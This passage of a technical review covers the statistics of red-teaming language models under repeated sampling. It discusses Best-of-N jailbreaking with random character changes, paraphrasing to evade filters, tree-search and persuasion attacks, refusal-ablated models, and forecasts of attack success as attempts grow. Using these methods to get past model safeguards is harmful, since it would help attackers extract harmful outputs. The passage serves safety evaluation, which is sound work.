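| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Some of these failures may be false alarms. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless output in 10,000, then over 10,000 outputs per prompt it would flag at least one output for 63% of entirely safe prompts. Only 17.9% of requests drew a flag with Olmo, so the judge must have been more reliable than that on Olmo's outputs, but it may have erred more often on other models. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but the general finding is more secure because Angell and colleagues could estimate many of the small probabilities in a second way, described below.

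### Testing at temperature 0

Setting the temperature to 0 reduces the variation between outputs, so one might argue that a tester needs only one output per prompt. In Larsen's tests of Llama 3.1 8B, a single output at temperature 0 matched the majority label of five for 98.7% of prompts, compared with 90.3% at temperature 1.0.

Setting the temperature to 0 doesn't remove the variation, because server load and rounding can still change the text. At temperature 0, Qwen 2.5 returned five identical texts for only 17.6% of Larsen's prompts. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) took 100 samples per prompt at each temperature and found that failures became rarer at low temperatures but did not disappear.

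The more serious problem is that a test at temperature 0 measures a different system from the one people use if they get another setting. Greedy decoding tends to round each prompt's $p$ to 0 or 1. Miller gives the example of true-or-false questions that the model answers in a single token. If its chance of being right is spread evenly across questions between one third and 1, its average score is 67% at temperature 1 and 75% at temperature 0. The same rounding makes a prompt that fails 20% of the time appear never to fail. It can also make the average less precise. If the chances are instead spread evenly between 0 and 1, the variance between questions triples, from 1/12 to 1/4, and resampling cannot reduce it.

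If a product runs at temperature 0, the tester should test it at 0. Most of the remaining uncertainty then comes from the choice of prompts, so the tester should use nearly the whole budget to make the number of prompts $K$ large, with a few repeats to check that the server is as deterministic as its operator believes.

### Estimating small probabilities without brute force

A prompt with a $p$ of one in a million will almost never fail in ten samples, as *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) points out. Measuring such a $p$ directly would take millions of samples. Several methods can estimate it with fewer, and most of them use a less safe version of the model, in which the failure is common.

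*Importance sampling* draws outputs from the less safe version and then corrects for having done so. Let $P(x)$ be the probability that the original model produces the output $x$, and $Q(x)$ the probability that the less safe version does. Each harmful output counts not as 1 but as $P(x)/Q(x)$, so the estimate from $k$ outputs is

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{P(x_i)}{Q(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

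where $h$ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. Suppose the less safe version produces harmful text 10% of the time, and each of those texts is 1,000 times less likely under the original model. Then 500 outputs contain about 50 failures, each with a weight of 0.001, and the estimate is 0.05/500, or one in 10,000. Direct sampling would need 10,000 outputs to see one such failure on average.

The estimate is right on average for any $Q$ that can produce every harmful output the original model can. The error in a single estimate depends on how closely $Q$ resembles the original model's harmful behaviour. Angell and colleagues build $Q$ by weakening the pattern in the model's activations associated with refusal. To keep $Q$ close to the original, they can weaken the pattern only partly, blend the two models' token probabilities, or switch to the original model after the first few tokens. They choose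 the combination of these methods using 10% of the requests and apply it to all of them.

The test used the 313 StrongREJECT requests and the same five models, and compared 1,000 weighted outputs per request with 10,000 direct ones. The estimates mostly agreed, and the reported saving is a factor of 10 to 20. The comparison left out requests with no failures in the 10,000 direct outputs, so it provides little evidence of the method's accuracy for probabilities far below one in 10,000. The method also requires access to the model's weights, which outside testers of commercial models usually don't have.

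*Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* describes *Logit Path Extrapolation*, a later method by Pernice and Aranguri (a rollout is one sampled output). The method blends the token scores of the original model with those of a version that has refusal removed. A setting $\alpha$ controls the blend, from 0 (the unsafe version) to 1 (the original). The tester measures the failure rate at values of $\alpha$ where failures are common enough to count, fits a straight line to the logarithm of the rate, and extends the line to $\alpha = 1$. For example, if the rate were 10% at 0.6, 1% at 0.7 and 0.1% at 0.8, the line would give 0.001% at $\alpha = 1$.

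Pernice and Aranguri tested this on Qwen 3 4B with prompts from HarmBench, another benchmark of harmful requests. Among prompts that had never failed in 100 outputs, they measured how well the method separated those that failed at least once in 100,000 outputs from those that never did. It separated them as well as direct sampling did with up to 30 times as many outputs. The factor of 30 therefore applies to ranking prompts, and the estimated rates could be more or less accurate than it suggests.

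The method also did better than importance sampling in this test, but the importance sampling drew directly from the version without refusal, with none of the blending and switching that Angell and colleagues use to reduce the error. Tuned importance sampling might have done better. More samples also bring an importance-sampling estimate closer to the truth, but they cannot correct the line if the relationship bends before $\alpha = 1$. The straight line is an empirical pattern, so far shown on one small model.

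Other methods don't need an unsafe version of the model. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method that samples only from the original model and repeatedly shifts computation towards partial outputs that look likely to end in a failure. Nazeri and colleagues search the tree of possible continuations and add up the exact probabilities of the harmful branches they find, which gives a lower bound on $p$ that is certain, provided the judge is right. For one prompt to Llama 3.2 3B at temperature 1.0, this lower bound was about 4 in 10 million, while direct sampling with the same amount of computation produced no failures and gave an upper bound of 5.2%. A lower bound above zero proves that the model can fail on the prompt, but it can't show that failures are rare.

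All these methods reduce the second term of the variance formula, the noise within each prompt. They don't change $\mathrm{Var}(p)/K$, which can be large even among prompts that mean the same thing. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the StrongREJECT requests in 25 ordinary ways each, without trying to trick the target model. For one request to Phi-4, the estimated $p$ was about one in a million in the original wording and 19% in the worst rewording. If users chose among the 26 wordings at random, at least 0.7% of their queries would fail, but a tester who sampled only the original wording would probably see no failures in 100,000 outputs.

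## Measuring success within n attempts

The simplest way to measure a worst-of-$n$ rate is to make $n$ attempts at every request and count the requests where the attacker succeeds at least once. A tester who records $M > n$ attempts per request can estimate the rate more precisely, and can also estimate it for every smaller number of attempts.

### Estimating the rate from stored attempts

Suppose $k$ of the $M$ stored attempts at a request succeeded. If the tester picked $n$ of the $M$ at random, the chance that the pick would include at least one success is

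$$1-\binom{M-k}{n}\bigg/\binom{M}{n}$$

If a request has 100 stored attempts, two of them successful, a random draw of $n = 10$ misses both successes only if both are among the 90 attempts left out. The probability of that is 90/100 × 89/99, or 80.9%, so the estimated chance of at least one success in 10 attempts is 19.1%. The average of these estimates over all requests is the worst-of-$n$ rate, ASR@n. *Depth, Not Breadth* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a study of repeated attacks on defended models, uses this formula and also reports the expected number of attempts up to the first success. For $M$ stored attempts with $k$ successes, that number is $(M+1)/(k+1)$, or about 34 in this example.

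A simpler method is to substitute the observed rate of 2% into $1-(1-p)^n$, which gives 18.3%. Because that curve flattens as $p$ grows, the simple estimate is too low on average. The bias can be large when $n$ is close to $M$. For a request with a true $p$ of 1% and 100 stored attempts, the simple estimate of the chance of success within 100 attempts averages 47%, while the true chance is 63%. The formula with binomial coefficients is right on average for any $n$ up to $M$.

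This method requires the tester to fix $M$ in advance and make all $M$ attempts, even if an early one succeeds. The attempts must also be interchangeable, so that their order carries no information. An attack that rewrites each prompt in response to the last refusal breaks this condition, so the tester must repeat the whole search instead.

### Best-of-N Jailbreaking

The best-known evidence on large numbers of attempts comes from the December 2024 paper by Hughes and colleagues. They sent each of 159 harmful requests from HarmBench up to 10,000 times at temperature 1, with random typographical changes each time. A language model judged the outputs, and the researchers then checked every flagged output by hand. They counted an output as a success if it gave information relevant to the harmful request, even if incomplete.

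| Model | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 66% | 85% | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 49% | 74% | 89% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 41% | 63% | 78% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 11% | 30% | 50% |

A single attempt with the plain request succeeded on one of 159 requests (0.6%) for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and on none for Gemini 1.5 Pro. The developers have since replaced all four models, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest, but they show how little we can learn about a persistent attacker from a one-attempt test.

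Requests also differ widely in their chance of success per attempt. If every request had the same chance on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a success rate of 41% at 100 attempts would imply a chance of about 0.5% per attempt, and practically every request would succeed within 10,000. But 35 of the 159 requests had not succeeded after 10,000 attempts. The success rate rose slowly but regularly with the number of attempts, and Hughes and colleagues fitted a power law to it.

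The figures for 100 and 1,000 attempts are probably somewhat too high. Each run ended at its first success, and the researchers estimated the rates for smaller $n$ by shuffling the attempts within each run. Since the success was originally last, shuffling could only move it earlier. The paper reports that the first successes were spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale. If they ranged from attempt 1 to attempt 10,000, half would have come within 100 attempts, but shuffling would put 61% there. The researchers could have avoided this bias by counting the runs that had succeeded within $n$ attempts. The bias doesn't affect the figures for 10,000 attempts.

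### One wording or many

Resending one fixed prompt tests only the randomness in the model's output. Changing the wording each time also tests whether some wordings work better than others. Suppose one wording in ten succeeds 10% of the time and the other nine never succeed. Someone who picks a wording at random and sends it 100 times has about a 10% chance of a success, because they will probably have picked a useless wording. Someone who picks a new wording at random for each of 100 attempts has a 63% chance, even though the average success rate per attempt is 1% in both cases.

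A fixed prompt can often succeed if it is sent many times. In *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025) repeatedly sent 100 unmodified HarmBench requests to Llama 3.1 8B at temperature 1. Their automated judge found a harmful output for 12% of the requests after one attempt, 31% after 10, 56% after 100 and 71% after 1,000. On a version of Llama 3 8B with a defence called circuit breakers, the rate rose from 1% to 13%.

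Varying the wording between attempts usually succeeds on more requests than resending the same prompt. Zhang and colleagues made 100 attempts at each of 100 requests on Llama 3.1 8B. Resending the same plain prompt succeeded on 52 requests, and randomly changing its characters succeeded on 89. Hughes and colleagues compared the two methods at 500 attempts on three commercial models, and the varied prompts succeeded on 3.5 to 22 times as many requests. At temperature 0, resending the plain request achieved almost nothing, but varied prompts remained effective on every model.

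The difference matters even more when a filter screens the prompts. A deterministic filter will block a fixed prompt every time or never, so 100 attempts with that prompt test the filter only once. In Zhang and colleagues' tests of Llama 3.1 8B with such a filter, the fixed plain prompt succeeded on 5 requests, while paraphrasing the request for each attempt succeeded on 52. A developer who tests a filter by resending the same prompts could therefore badly overestimate its protection.

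Zhang and colleagues also give an example in which the per-attempt rate is misleading. They tested two defences on Gemma 2 9B, using one fixed prompt for each of 100 requests and sending each prompt 100 times. The first defence asks the model to assess a request before answering it, all in one output, and it stopped 99.8% of attempts. The second is a separate filter, which stopped 95.6%. Yet attacks succeeded at least once on 12 of the 100 requests under the first defence and on 10 under the second. The first let through about 20 attempts spread over 12 requests, while the second let through about 440 concentrated on 10. The first defence makes a new safety decision with every output, so an attacker who keeps trying gets many chances to get past it. It looks about twenty times better than the second when measured by attempts, but the gap between 12 and 10 requests is too small to rank the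 two.

### What it means to have found a jailbreak

After finding prompts that worked, Hughes and colleagues sent each of them another 100 times. At temperature 1 the prompts worked again in only a minority of attempts:

| Model | Share of resends that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 46.0% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 44.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 26.4% |
| GPT-4o | 24.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 15.5% |
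| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14.9% |

These six figures average 28.6%. The paper gives about 20%, 30% and 32% in different places, so the figures for individual models are safer to quote. At temperature 0 the averages were slightly higher, and most prompts worked either nearly every time or almost never.

The low rates are partly due to how the search selects prompts. A search that stops at the first success favours wordings with a high $p$, but it also picks up weak wordings that happened to succeed. Suppose one wording in 100 succeeds half the time and the rest succeed once in 1,000. The average attempt then succeeds 0.6% of the time. The prompt that the search finds will succeed on 42% of resends on average, because it is a strong wording in only about five cases out of six. In general, the expected success rate on resending is $E[p^2]/E[p]$, taken over the wordings that the search tries. If all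 wordings had the same $p$, the prompt found would succeed no more often than any other.

The statement "a jailbreak was found" means that at least one attempt succeeded. Readers can't tell from it whether the prompt works reliably, and without the number of attempts they can't tell much about how hard the search was. It would be more useful to report, for example, that one of 400 prompts produced a failure and that the same prompt did so again in 9 of 50 resends.

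A low success rate on resending should not reassure the developer much. A prompt with a $p$ of 15% has an 80% chance of working at least once in ten tries, and one success may be all its user needs. A low rate also makes it easy to dismiss a bug report by mistake. A developer who resends such a prompt once will fail to reproduce the problem 85% of the time, and needs 19 resends for a 95% chance of reproducing it. After a fix, a few clean resends of the reported prompt do not show that the fix worked, and even many clean resends leave other wordings untested.

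### Attacks that learn from earlier attempts

More recent measurements often use attacks that adapt to the model's replies, so one "attempt" can include a series of prompts. Franco (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 on 7,826 harmful requests in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*. One attack sends a single prompt that uses a persuasion technique. Another is a tree search, in which a second language model writes several prompts, keeps the promising ones and develops them further, for up to three rounds. Franco counts one complete run of an attack on one request as one attempt.

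| Quantity | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion, one prompt per request | 3.00% | 0.42% |
| Tree search, one run per request | 8.52% | 5.02% |
| Both attacks, share of all runs that succeeded | 5.76% | 2.72% |
| Requests on which at least one of the two succeeded | 8.5% to 11.5% | 5.0% to 5.4% |

The first row is a rate per prompt as well as per request. The second row is a rate per request for an attacker who may send many prompts, and the study gives no success rate for the individual prompts within a search. The study's combined figure, in the third row, averages over runs. Someone who can use both attacks on a request does better than that average. The study doesn't report how much better, but we can work out a range from its counts. On Opus 4.8 the two attacks had 902 successes in total, 667 of them from the tree search. The number of requests on which at least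 one attack succeeded is therefore between 667 and 902, which gives the range in the last row.

The same reasoning applies to a third family of attacks, which disguise each request in six fixed ways. They succeeded in 80 of 46,956 attempts on Opus 4.8, or 0.17%. Those attempts covered only 7,826 requests, so the share of requests with at least one success could be as high as 1.0%.

Franco also shows the effect of leaving out runs that got no answer. Across the persuasion and tree-search runs, Opus 4.8 returned some text in 91.0% and Fable 5 in only 56.1%. Among the tree-search runs that got an answer, the success rate was 10.1% for Opus 4.8 and 9.7% for Fable 5, so Fable 5's advantage under that attack nearly disappears. For a claim about the harm an attacker can cause, the runs without an answer belong in the denominator, because an empty reply gives the attacker nothing. The rate among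 answered runs helps identify which part of the system provides the protection.

### Judge errors add up

Every additional output gives the judge another chance to raise a false alarm. If a judge wrongly flags a share $f$ of harmless outputs, and its errors are independent, a perfectly safe model will have a measured ASR@n of

$$1-(1-f)^n$$

With a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the chance of wrongly flagging at least one harmless output is 0.1% for one attempt, 9.5% for 100 and 63% for 1,000. Keeping it below 5% at 1,000 attempts would require a false-positive rate of no more than about 1 in 20,000. Real errors tend to cluster on particular requests, which makes this chance smaller than the formula predicts, but a judge that looks excellent on single outputs can still be useless for large $n$. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026)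 adds that a judge whose verdicts are sampled can have a similar effect when the tester consults it repeatedly.

Missed failures, by contrast, lower the measured rate proportionally less as $n$ grows. If a judge catches only 80% of failures, the measured rate for a prompt with a $p$ of 1% falls from 1% to 0.8% at one attempt, a loss of one fifth. At 300 attempts it falls only from 95% to 91%, because there are three failures on average and the judge needs to catch only one. For large $n$, it can therefore be better to use a judge that requires stronger evidence before counting a failure, even if it misses more of them.

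Judges can also diverge widely on the same test. When Nguyen and colleagues sent their 50 unmodified requests to Llama 2 7B 100 times each, in a study of October 2026, two other automated judges gave much higher rates than the language-model judge:

| Judge | Requests with at least one success in 100 outputs |
|---|---|
| Search for stock refusal phrases | 100% |
| Trained classifier | 80% |
| Language model with scoring instructions | 50% |
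| Informal check by hand | about 42% |

The phrase search reached 100% because each request needed only one output without a listed refusal phrase, and some of the outputs were incoherent text that repeated words from the request. The manual check relied on one author's subjective judgement, so the 42% is only a rough estimate.

A judge's *precision*, the share of flagged outputs that are really harmful, depends on both the judge and the model under test. Suppose a judge catches every failure and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless outputs. If 1% of outputs are failures, 91% of its flags are correct, but that share drops to 9% if only 0.01% of outputs are failures. Precision measured on a model that fails often therefore doesn't apply to a safer one.

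In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), human reviewers labelled 6,642 outputs from four open models, all of which an automated judge had flagged as harmful. By the paper's counts, the reviewers agreed with the judge on 1,437 of them (22%), although the paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless outputs. In its main example, best-of-n had the highest reported success rate of the attacks compared, but the lowest once the rate was multiplied by the judge's precision.

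That correction is too harsh when the judge has flagged several outputs for the same request, since only one of them needs to be real. At a precision of 22%, ten flagged outputs would include at least one real failure 92% of the time, if the errors are independent. The paper therefore recommends collecting several flagged outputs per request instead of stopping at the first. Beyer and colleagues corrected their results in this way after two people checked 400 flagged outputs and found a precision between 54% and 59%. For one attack on Llama 3.1 8B, the success rate within 50 attempts fell only from 65% to 62%. This calculation relies heavily on the errors being independent. A judge that misreads one harmless kind of answer to a request may flag all ten copies of it, and the nine extra flags then add no evidence of a real failure.

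Reading the flagged outputs is a better remedy. The reader can stop at the first confirmed failure for each request, so a test with 159 requests needs at most 159 confirmations, even if it produced over a million outputs. Requests with only false alarms take longer because the reader has to check all of their flagged outputs.

Reported successes should be checked before the attack stops. If a false alarm ends the run and a reviewer later rejects it, the request counts as safe even though the attacker had attempts left. Hughes and colleagues attribute the apparent plateau in success rates on Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 at high $n$ to this problem. It may also have affected one of Franco's attacks, which could send up to 96 prompts per request and stopped when its own scorer reported a success. A panel of five other models reviewed the reported successes and upheld those that at least four judged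 to be real. On Opus 4.8, the panel upheld 15.5% of this attack's reported successes, compared with about 55% for the single persuasive prompt and for the tree search. More prompts per run mean more chances for a false alarm, which would explain at least part of the gap, though the attacks also differ in other ways.

### Attempts that are not really separate

A test can also contain fewer attempts than it appears to. Zhang and colleagues found this problem in their own experiments. One of their attacks sent the same prompt a hundred times for each request, to a model running at temperature 0 with a fixed seed. The outputs differed only through small numerical effects of server batching, so the hundred outputs were effectively one attempt. The researchers raised the temperature to 1.0 and reran all the experiments.

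Such copies usually make a model look safer than it is. If a prompt has a $p$ of 1% and the tester stores 100 copies of a single output, the measured ASR@100 is 1% on average, while 100 separate attempts would give 63%. A success rate that hardly rises with $n$ can be a symptom, but the curve would also be flat if each prompt always or never succeeded.

In their July 2026 paper, Zhang and colleagues therefore propose that testers report the share of distinct responses. For each request, the tester counts the different texts among the $n$ outputs, then takes the median over requests and divides it by $n$. In their corrected experiments, this share was between 0.97 and 1.00. The 1,000 outputs about Richard Feynman that Thinking Machines collected at temperature 0 contained 80 different texts, which would give a share of 0.08.

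A low share of distinct outputs should prompt an investigation, but it doesn't always mean that the test is faulty. A filter typically returns the same standard message each time it blocks a prompt, so a system that blocks everything scores close to zero because its defence is working. A high share doesn't prove that the attempts were separate. Two outputs that differ by one comma count as distinct, so a hundred refusals with slightly different apologies would score 100%.

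## Predicting success at attempt counts that were not tested

A tester who has made 100 attempts at each request can estimate the worst-of-$n$ rate for any $n$ up to 100, but an attacker may be able to afford 10,000. To predict the rate at 10,000, the tester has to assume something about how the curve continues. Hughes and colleagues found a candidate in their best-of-$n$ data, where the success rate on most models roughly followed

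$$-\log(\text{ASR@}n) = a\,n^{-b}$$

with the natural logarithm and two constants, $a$ and $b$, fitted to each model. This is a power law, which means that multiplying $n$ by ten always divides the left-hand side by the same number, $10^b$.

In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) report fitted values of $b$ from 0.26 for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 0.49 for GPT-4o mini. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet they report $a$ = 3.44 and $b$ = 0.312, so making ten times as many attempts roughly halves $-\log(\text{ASR})$. The formula gives success rates of 44%, 67% and 82% at 100, 1,000 and 10,000 attempts, compared with the 41%, 63% and 78% that Hughes and colleagues reported. The fitted values of $b$ are probably a little low, because the shuffling that inflated the reported rates at small $n$ also flattened the curves.

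Hughes and colleagues also tested the law's forecasts by fitting it to the rates up to 1,000 attempts and extending it to 10,000. For text prompts, the forecasts were off by 4.4 percentage points on average, and they were too low for the most vulnerable models.

### Why the average follows a power law

The regularity is puzzling because no single request follows it. If each attempt at a request has probability $p$ of producing a failure, the probability that $n$ attempts produce no failure is $(1-p)^n$, which falls exponentially with $n$.

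Schaeffer and colleagues found that the spread of $p$ across requests explains this. Suppose $p$ is 10% for a third of the requests, 1% for another third and 0.1% for the rest. The table shows the share of requests still unbroken.

| Attempts | $p$ = 10% | $p$ = 1% | $p$ = 0.1% | All requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 90% | 99% | 75% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 37% | 90% | 42% |
| 1,000 | 0% | 0.004% | 37% | 12% |
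| 10,000 | 0% | 0% | 0.005% | 0.002% |

The share in the last column falls slowly up to 1,000 attempts because, whenever one group runs out, most of a harder group remains. After that there is no harder group, and the share drops sharply. The slow decline can continue indefinitely only if there are always some requests with a still smaller $p$.

The paper's theorem says exactly how many. Let $f(p)$ be the density of success probabilities across requests. If, for small $p$,

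$$f(p) \approx C\,p^{\,b-1}$$

then for large $n$

$$-\log(\text{ASR@}n) \approx C\,\Gamma(b)\,n^{-b}$$

where $C$ is a constant and $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. The converse also holds under mild conditions. A power law in $n$ with exponent $b$ therefore requires a density that behaves like $p^{b-1}$ near zero.

A rough calculation shows where the exponent comes from. After $n$ attempts, nearly all requests with a $p$ well above $1/n$ are broken, and nearly all those with a $p$ well below $1/n$ are not. So the unbroken share is close to the share of requests with a $p$ below $1/n$. Integrating the density from 0 to $1/n$ gives $(C/b)\,n^{-b}$, which has the right exponent and only a slightly different constant. (When the success rate is near 100%, $-\log(\text{ASR})$ and the unbroken share are almost equal.)

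When $b$ is small, many requests are very hard. At $b$ = 0.312, about half of the requests with a $p$ below one in 1,000 also have a $p$ below one in 10,000, compared with a tenth at $b$ = 1.

The same reasoning explains the exception in the data. On Llama 3 8B, the success rate rose faster than any power law. All 159 requests succeeded at least once within the 10,000 attempts allowed, so the test set had no group of requests with tiny success probabilities. Once the easier requests had succeeded, the failure rate could only fall exponentially, at the pace set by the hardest requests.

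Schaeffer and colleagues checked the explanation against the jailbreak results and an earlier experiment in which models attempted 128 mathematics problems 10,000 times each. The mathematics data are the better evidence. The jailbreak runs stopped at the first success, so they provide little information about each request's own curve, and the researchers acknowledge in the paper's appendix that the attempts were not strictly independent. Their two ways of estimating $b$ also agreed less closely on the jailbreak data.

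It is less clear why success probabilities should be distributed like this. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that benchmark designers deliberately choose problems with a spread of difficulty, and that researchers are more likely to write about a curve if it is a tidy power law. Both suggestions imply that $b$ depends on the list of requests as much as on the model. A developer who measures $b$ on one benchmark shouldn't expect the same value for another benchmark or for real attackers' requests.

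### Forecasting from a Beta distribution

If the spread of $p$ determines the curve, a tester can estimate the spread first and calculate the curve from it. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* does this with a method called SABER. It assumes that the success probabilities follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family on the interval from 0 to 1 with density proportional to $p^{\alpha-1}(1-p)^{\beta-1}$ and mean $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$. The expected success rate within $n$ attempts is then

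$$\text{ASR@}n = 1-\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)\,\Gamma(\beta+n)}{\Gamma(\beta)\,\Gamma(\alpha+\beta+n)}$$

and for large $n$ this simplifies to

$$\text{ASR@}n \approx 1-\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,n^{-\alpha}$$

Near zero the Beta density behaves like $p^{\alpha-1}$, so $\alpha$ plays the part of $b$ in the theorem. A smaller $\alpha$ means slower growth at large $n$. (The paper says the opposite at one point, but its formulas are clear.)

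Take $\alpha$ = 0.4 and $\beta$ = 4, values that the paper uses in a simulation. The mean success probability is 9.1%.

| Attempts | Beta distribution | Every request at 9.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 10 | 41% | 61% |
| 100 | 74% | 99.99% |
| 1,000 | 89% | nearly 100% |

Two tests with the same one-attempt result can lead to very different forecasts. The figures in the middle column come from the exact formula. The simplified formula is accurate from about 100 attempts upward in this example, but it gives 33% at 10 attempts and a negative number at one attempt.

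To estimate $\alpha$ and $\beta$, the tester makes $m$ attempts at each request, counts the successes, and finds the values that make those counts most likely. Fitting the counts is better than fitting the observed success rates, because a request with no successes in 100 attempts may have a $p$ of zero or of half a percent. The baseline in the paper's comparison puts each observed rate into $1-(1-p)^n$, so it predicts that a request with no successes in 100 attempts will never succeed, however large $n$ is.

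The version of SABER that worked best also uses the success rate measured at $m$ attempts as an anchor:

$$\text{ASR@}n \approx 1-(1-\text{ASR@}m)\left(\frac{m}{n}\right)^{\alpha}$$

This formula doesn't need $\beta$, and it corrects some of the error that arises if the true distribution isn't quite a Beta. In the example, 26% of requests are unbroken after 100 attempts. Multiplying by $0.1^{0.4}$, or 0.40, gives 10.5% at 1,000 attempts, close to the exact 10.6%.

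The main experiment used 100 attempts per request to predict the success rate at 1,000 attempts. It covered the 159 HarmBench requests and all twelve combinations of three attacks, two models (GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 8B) and two judges. SABER's mean absolute error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the baseline. The paper's introduction gives SABER's error as 1.25, but the twelve errors in its results table average 1.66.

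Even much smaller tests gave useful forecasts for attempt counts not far above those tested. In one combination, a test with ten attempts per request forecast a rate of 93.1% at 50 attempts. The measured rate was 93.3%, and the baseline forecast was 70.6%. Reducing the number of requests from 159 to 40 raised the average error only from 1.7 to 2.9 percentage points.

These results support forecasts over a factor of ten in $n$ for attacks and models like the ones in the test. However, nine of the twelve main forecasts were too low and only two were too high. The largest miss was a forecast of 82.5% where the measured rate was 88.6%. SABER can also give a confidence interval, but it covers only the uncertainty in estimating $\alpha$, not the possibility that the Beta distribution has the wrong shape near zero.

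### Attacks that change places

The attack that succeeds more often in a one-attempt test may be less effective when an attacker can try many times. In the SABER experiments on GPT-4.1-mini, ADV-LLM, an attack in which a trained model writes strings to add to the prompt, had a higher success rate at one attempt than random character changes. By 15 attempts the random changes had overtaken it, and at 1,000 they had succeeded on 92.6% of requests, against 75.2% for ADV-LLM.

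The ranking of two attacks can change with the number of attempts. Suppose attack X works half the time on 20% of requests and never on the rest, while attack Y works 3% of the time on every request. At one attempt, X has an average success rate of 10% and Y has 3%. But X can never exceed 20%, while Y passes it at the eighth attempt and reaches 95% at 100. A comparison at $n$ = 1 measures the average success probability, whereas a comparison at large $n$ depends on how many requests have a very small success probability.

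The order of two *models* can flip in the same way, so a developer who chooses between two versions on their one-attempt rates may pick the one that does worse against persistent attackers. The growth rate strongly affects how many attempts an attacker needs. Suppose two models both have a 74% success rate after 100 attempts, but $\alpha$ is 0.4 for one and 0.8 for the other. By the anchored formula, an attacker would need about 6,200 attempts per request to reach 95% on the first model and about 800 on the second.

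### Does the exponent stay constant?

SABER and the original power law both assume that the density of $p$ keeps following a power of $p$ all the way down to zero. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes this and proposes that $p$ has a log-normal distribution across requests, meaning that the logarithm of $p$ follows a bell curve.

The idea comes from a physical picture in which each request has a baseline barrier to harmful output and each wording adds its own random barrier. This picture leads to five parameters, which also describe what happens when an attacker resends each wording several times or changes the temperature. When each wording gets one output, only the mean and spread of the bell curve matter.

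A log-normal distribution contains fewer extremely small values than any power law. Biroli's fit for the model Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct has a median $p$ of 1.2%, and one standard deviation corresponds to a factor of 5.8:

| $p$ below | Share of requests |
|---|---|
| 1.2% | 50% |
| 0.21% | 16% |
| 0.036% | 2.3% |
| 0.006% | 0.13% |

From each row to the next, $p$ falls by a factor of 5.8, while the share falls by factors of 3, 7 and then 17. Under a power law, the share would fall by the same factor every time. The unbroken share after $n$ attempts is roughly the share with $p$ below $1/n$, so the exponent must grow with $n$, and in the long run it grows in proportion to $\log n$.

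In Biroli's data, the exponent grows with the number of attempts. On Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, with the model Granite Guardian as the judge, it rose from 0.33 at 30 attempts to 0.49 at 100, 0.74 at 1,000 and 0.89 at 3,000. The HarmBench classifier, a stricter judge, gave lower values that also rose steadily, from 0.13 to 0.65.

A rising exponent doesn't rule out a Beta distribution. In the example with $\alpha$ = 0.4 and $\beta$ = 4, the exponent of the unbroken share averages 0.19 between 1 and 10 attempts and 0.35 between 10 and 100. But it levels off at 0.4, whereas Biroli found no levelling off on this model up to 3,000 attempts.

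In the most direct test, Biroli fitted each law to data from the first 100 wordings of 400 AdvBench requests, predicted the unbroken share for up to 10,000 wordings, and compared the predictions with a separate run of that length. He tested the 7B and 3B versions of Qwen 2.5 Instruct, each with three ways of deciding what counted as harmful. The log-normal law was off by a factor of 1.05 to 1.23, the Beta law by 1.26 to 1.95, and a plain power law by 1.4 to 20. The log-normal law was also the most accurate when he fitted the laws to half of the requests and predicted the other half.

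This result is not conclusive. Biroli fitted the law to five open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, but only the two Qwen models had runs of 10,000 attempts. His main attack adds random noise to the numerical vectors that represent the prompt inside the model, which nobody can do through a chat window. He also checked the character changes used by Hughes and colleagues, but only on one model with 100 wordings per request. The law fit at that small $n$, but the check didn't test forecasts at large $n$. When he repeated the test with 200 HarmBench requests and two stricter ways of judging, all the laws predicted the result about equally well. In that test, 86 requests under one way of judging and 135 under the other never succeeded in 1,950 attempts.

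The log-normal forecast also used far more data than a tester would normally have. For each request, Biroli drew 300 outputs for each of the 100 wordings. That makes 30,000 outputs, three times as many as in the run he was predicting. The result is therefore more useful as evidence about the shape of the distribution than as a way to forecast from few outputs.

Still, two independent results agree on the direction of the error. If the exponent grows with $n$, a law with a constant exponent fitted at small $n$ will predict too many unbroken requests, and so too low a success rate. Nine of SABER's twelve forecasts were too low, and so were those of Hughes and colleagues for the most vulnerable models. Low forecasts are dangerous in a safety claim because they make the model look more resistant than it is.

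### A crossover to exponential decay

Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, describe an even faster decline. They studied the effect of adding a string of characters that an attack algorithm has optimised to get past the model's training. Without such a string, they found the usual power law. With one, the unbroken share on weaker models followed

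$$1-\text{ASR@}n \approx C\,n^{-\nu}\,e^{-\mu n}$$

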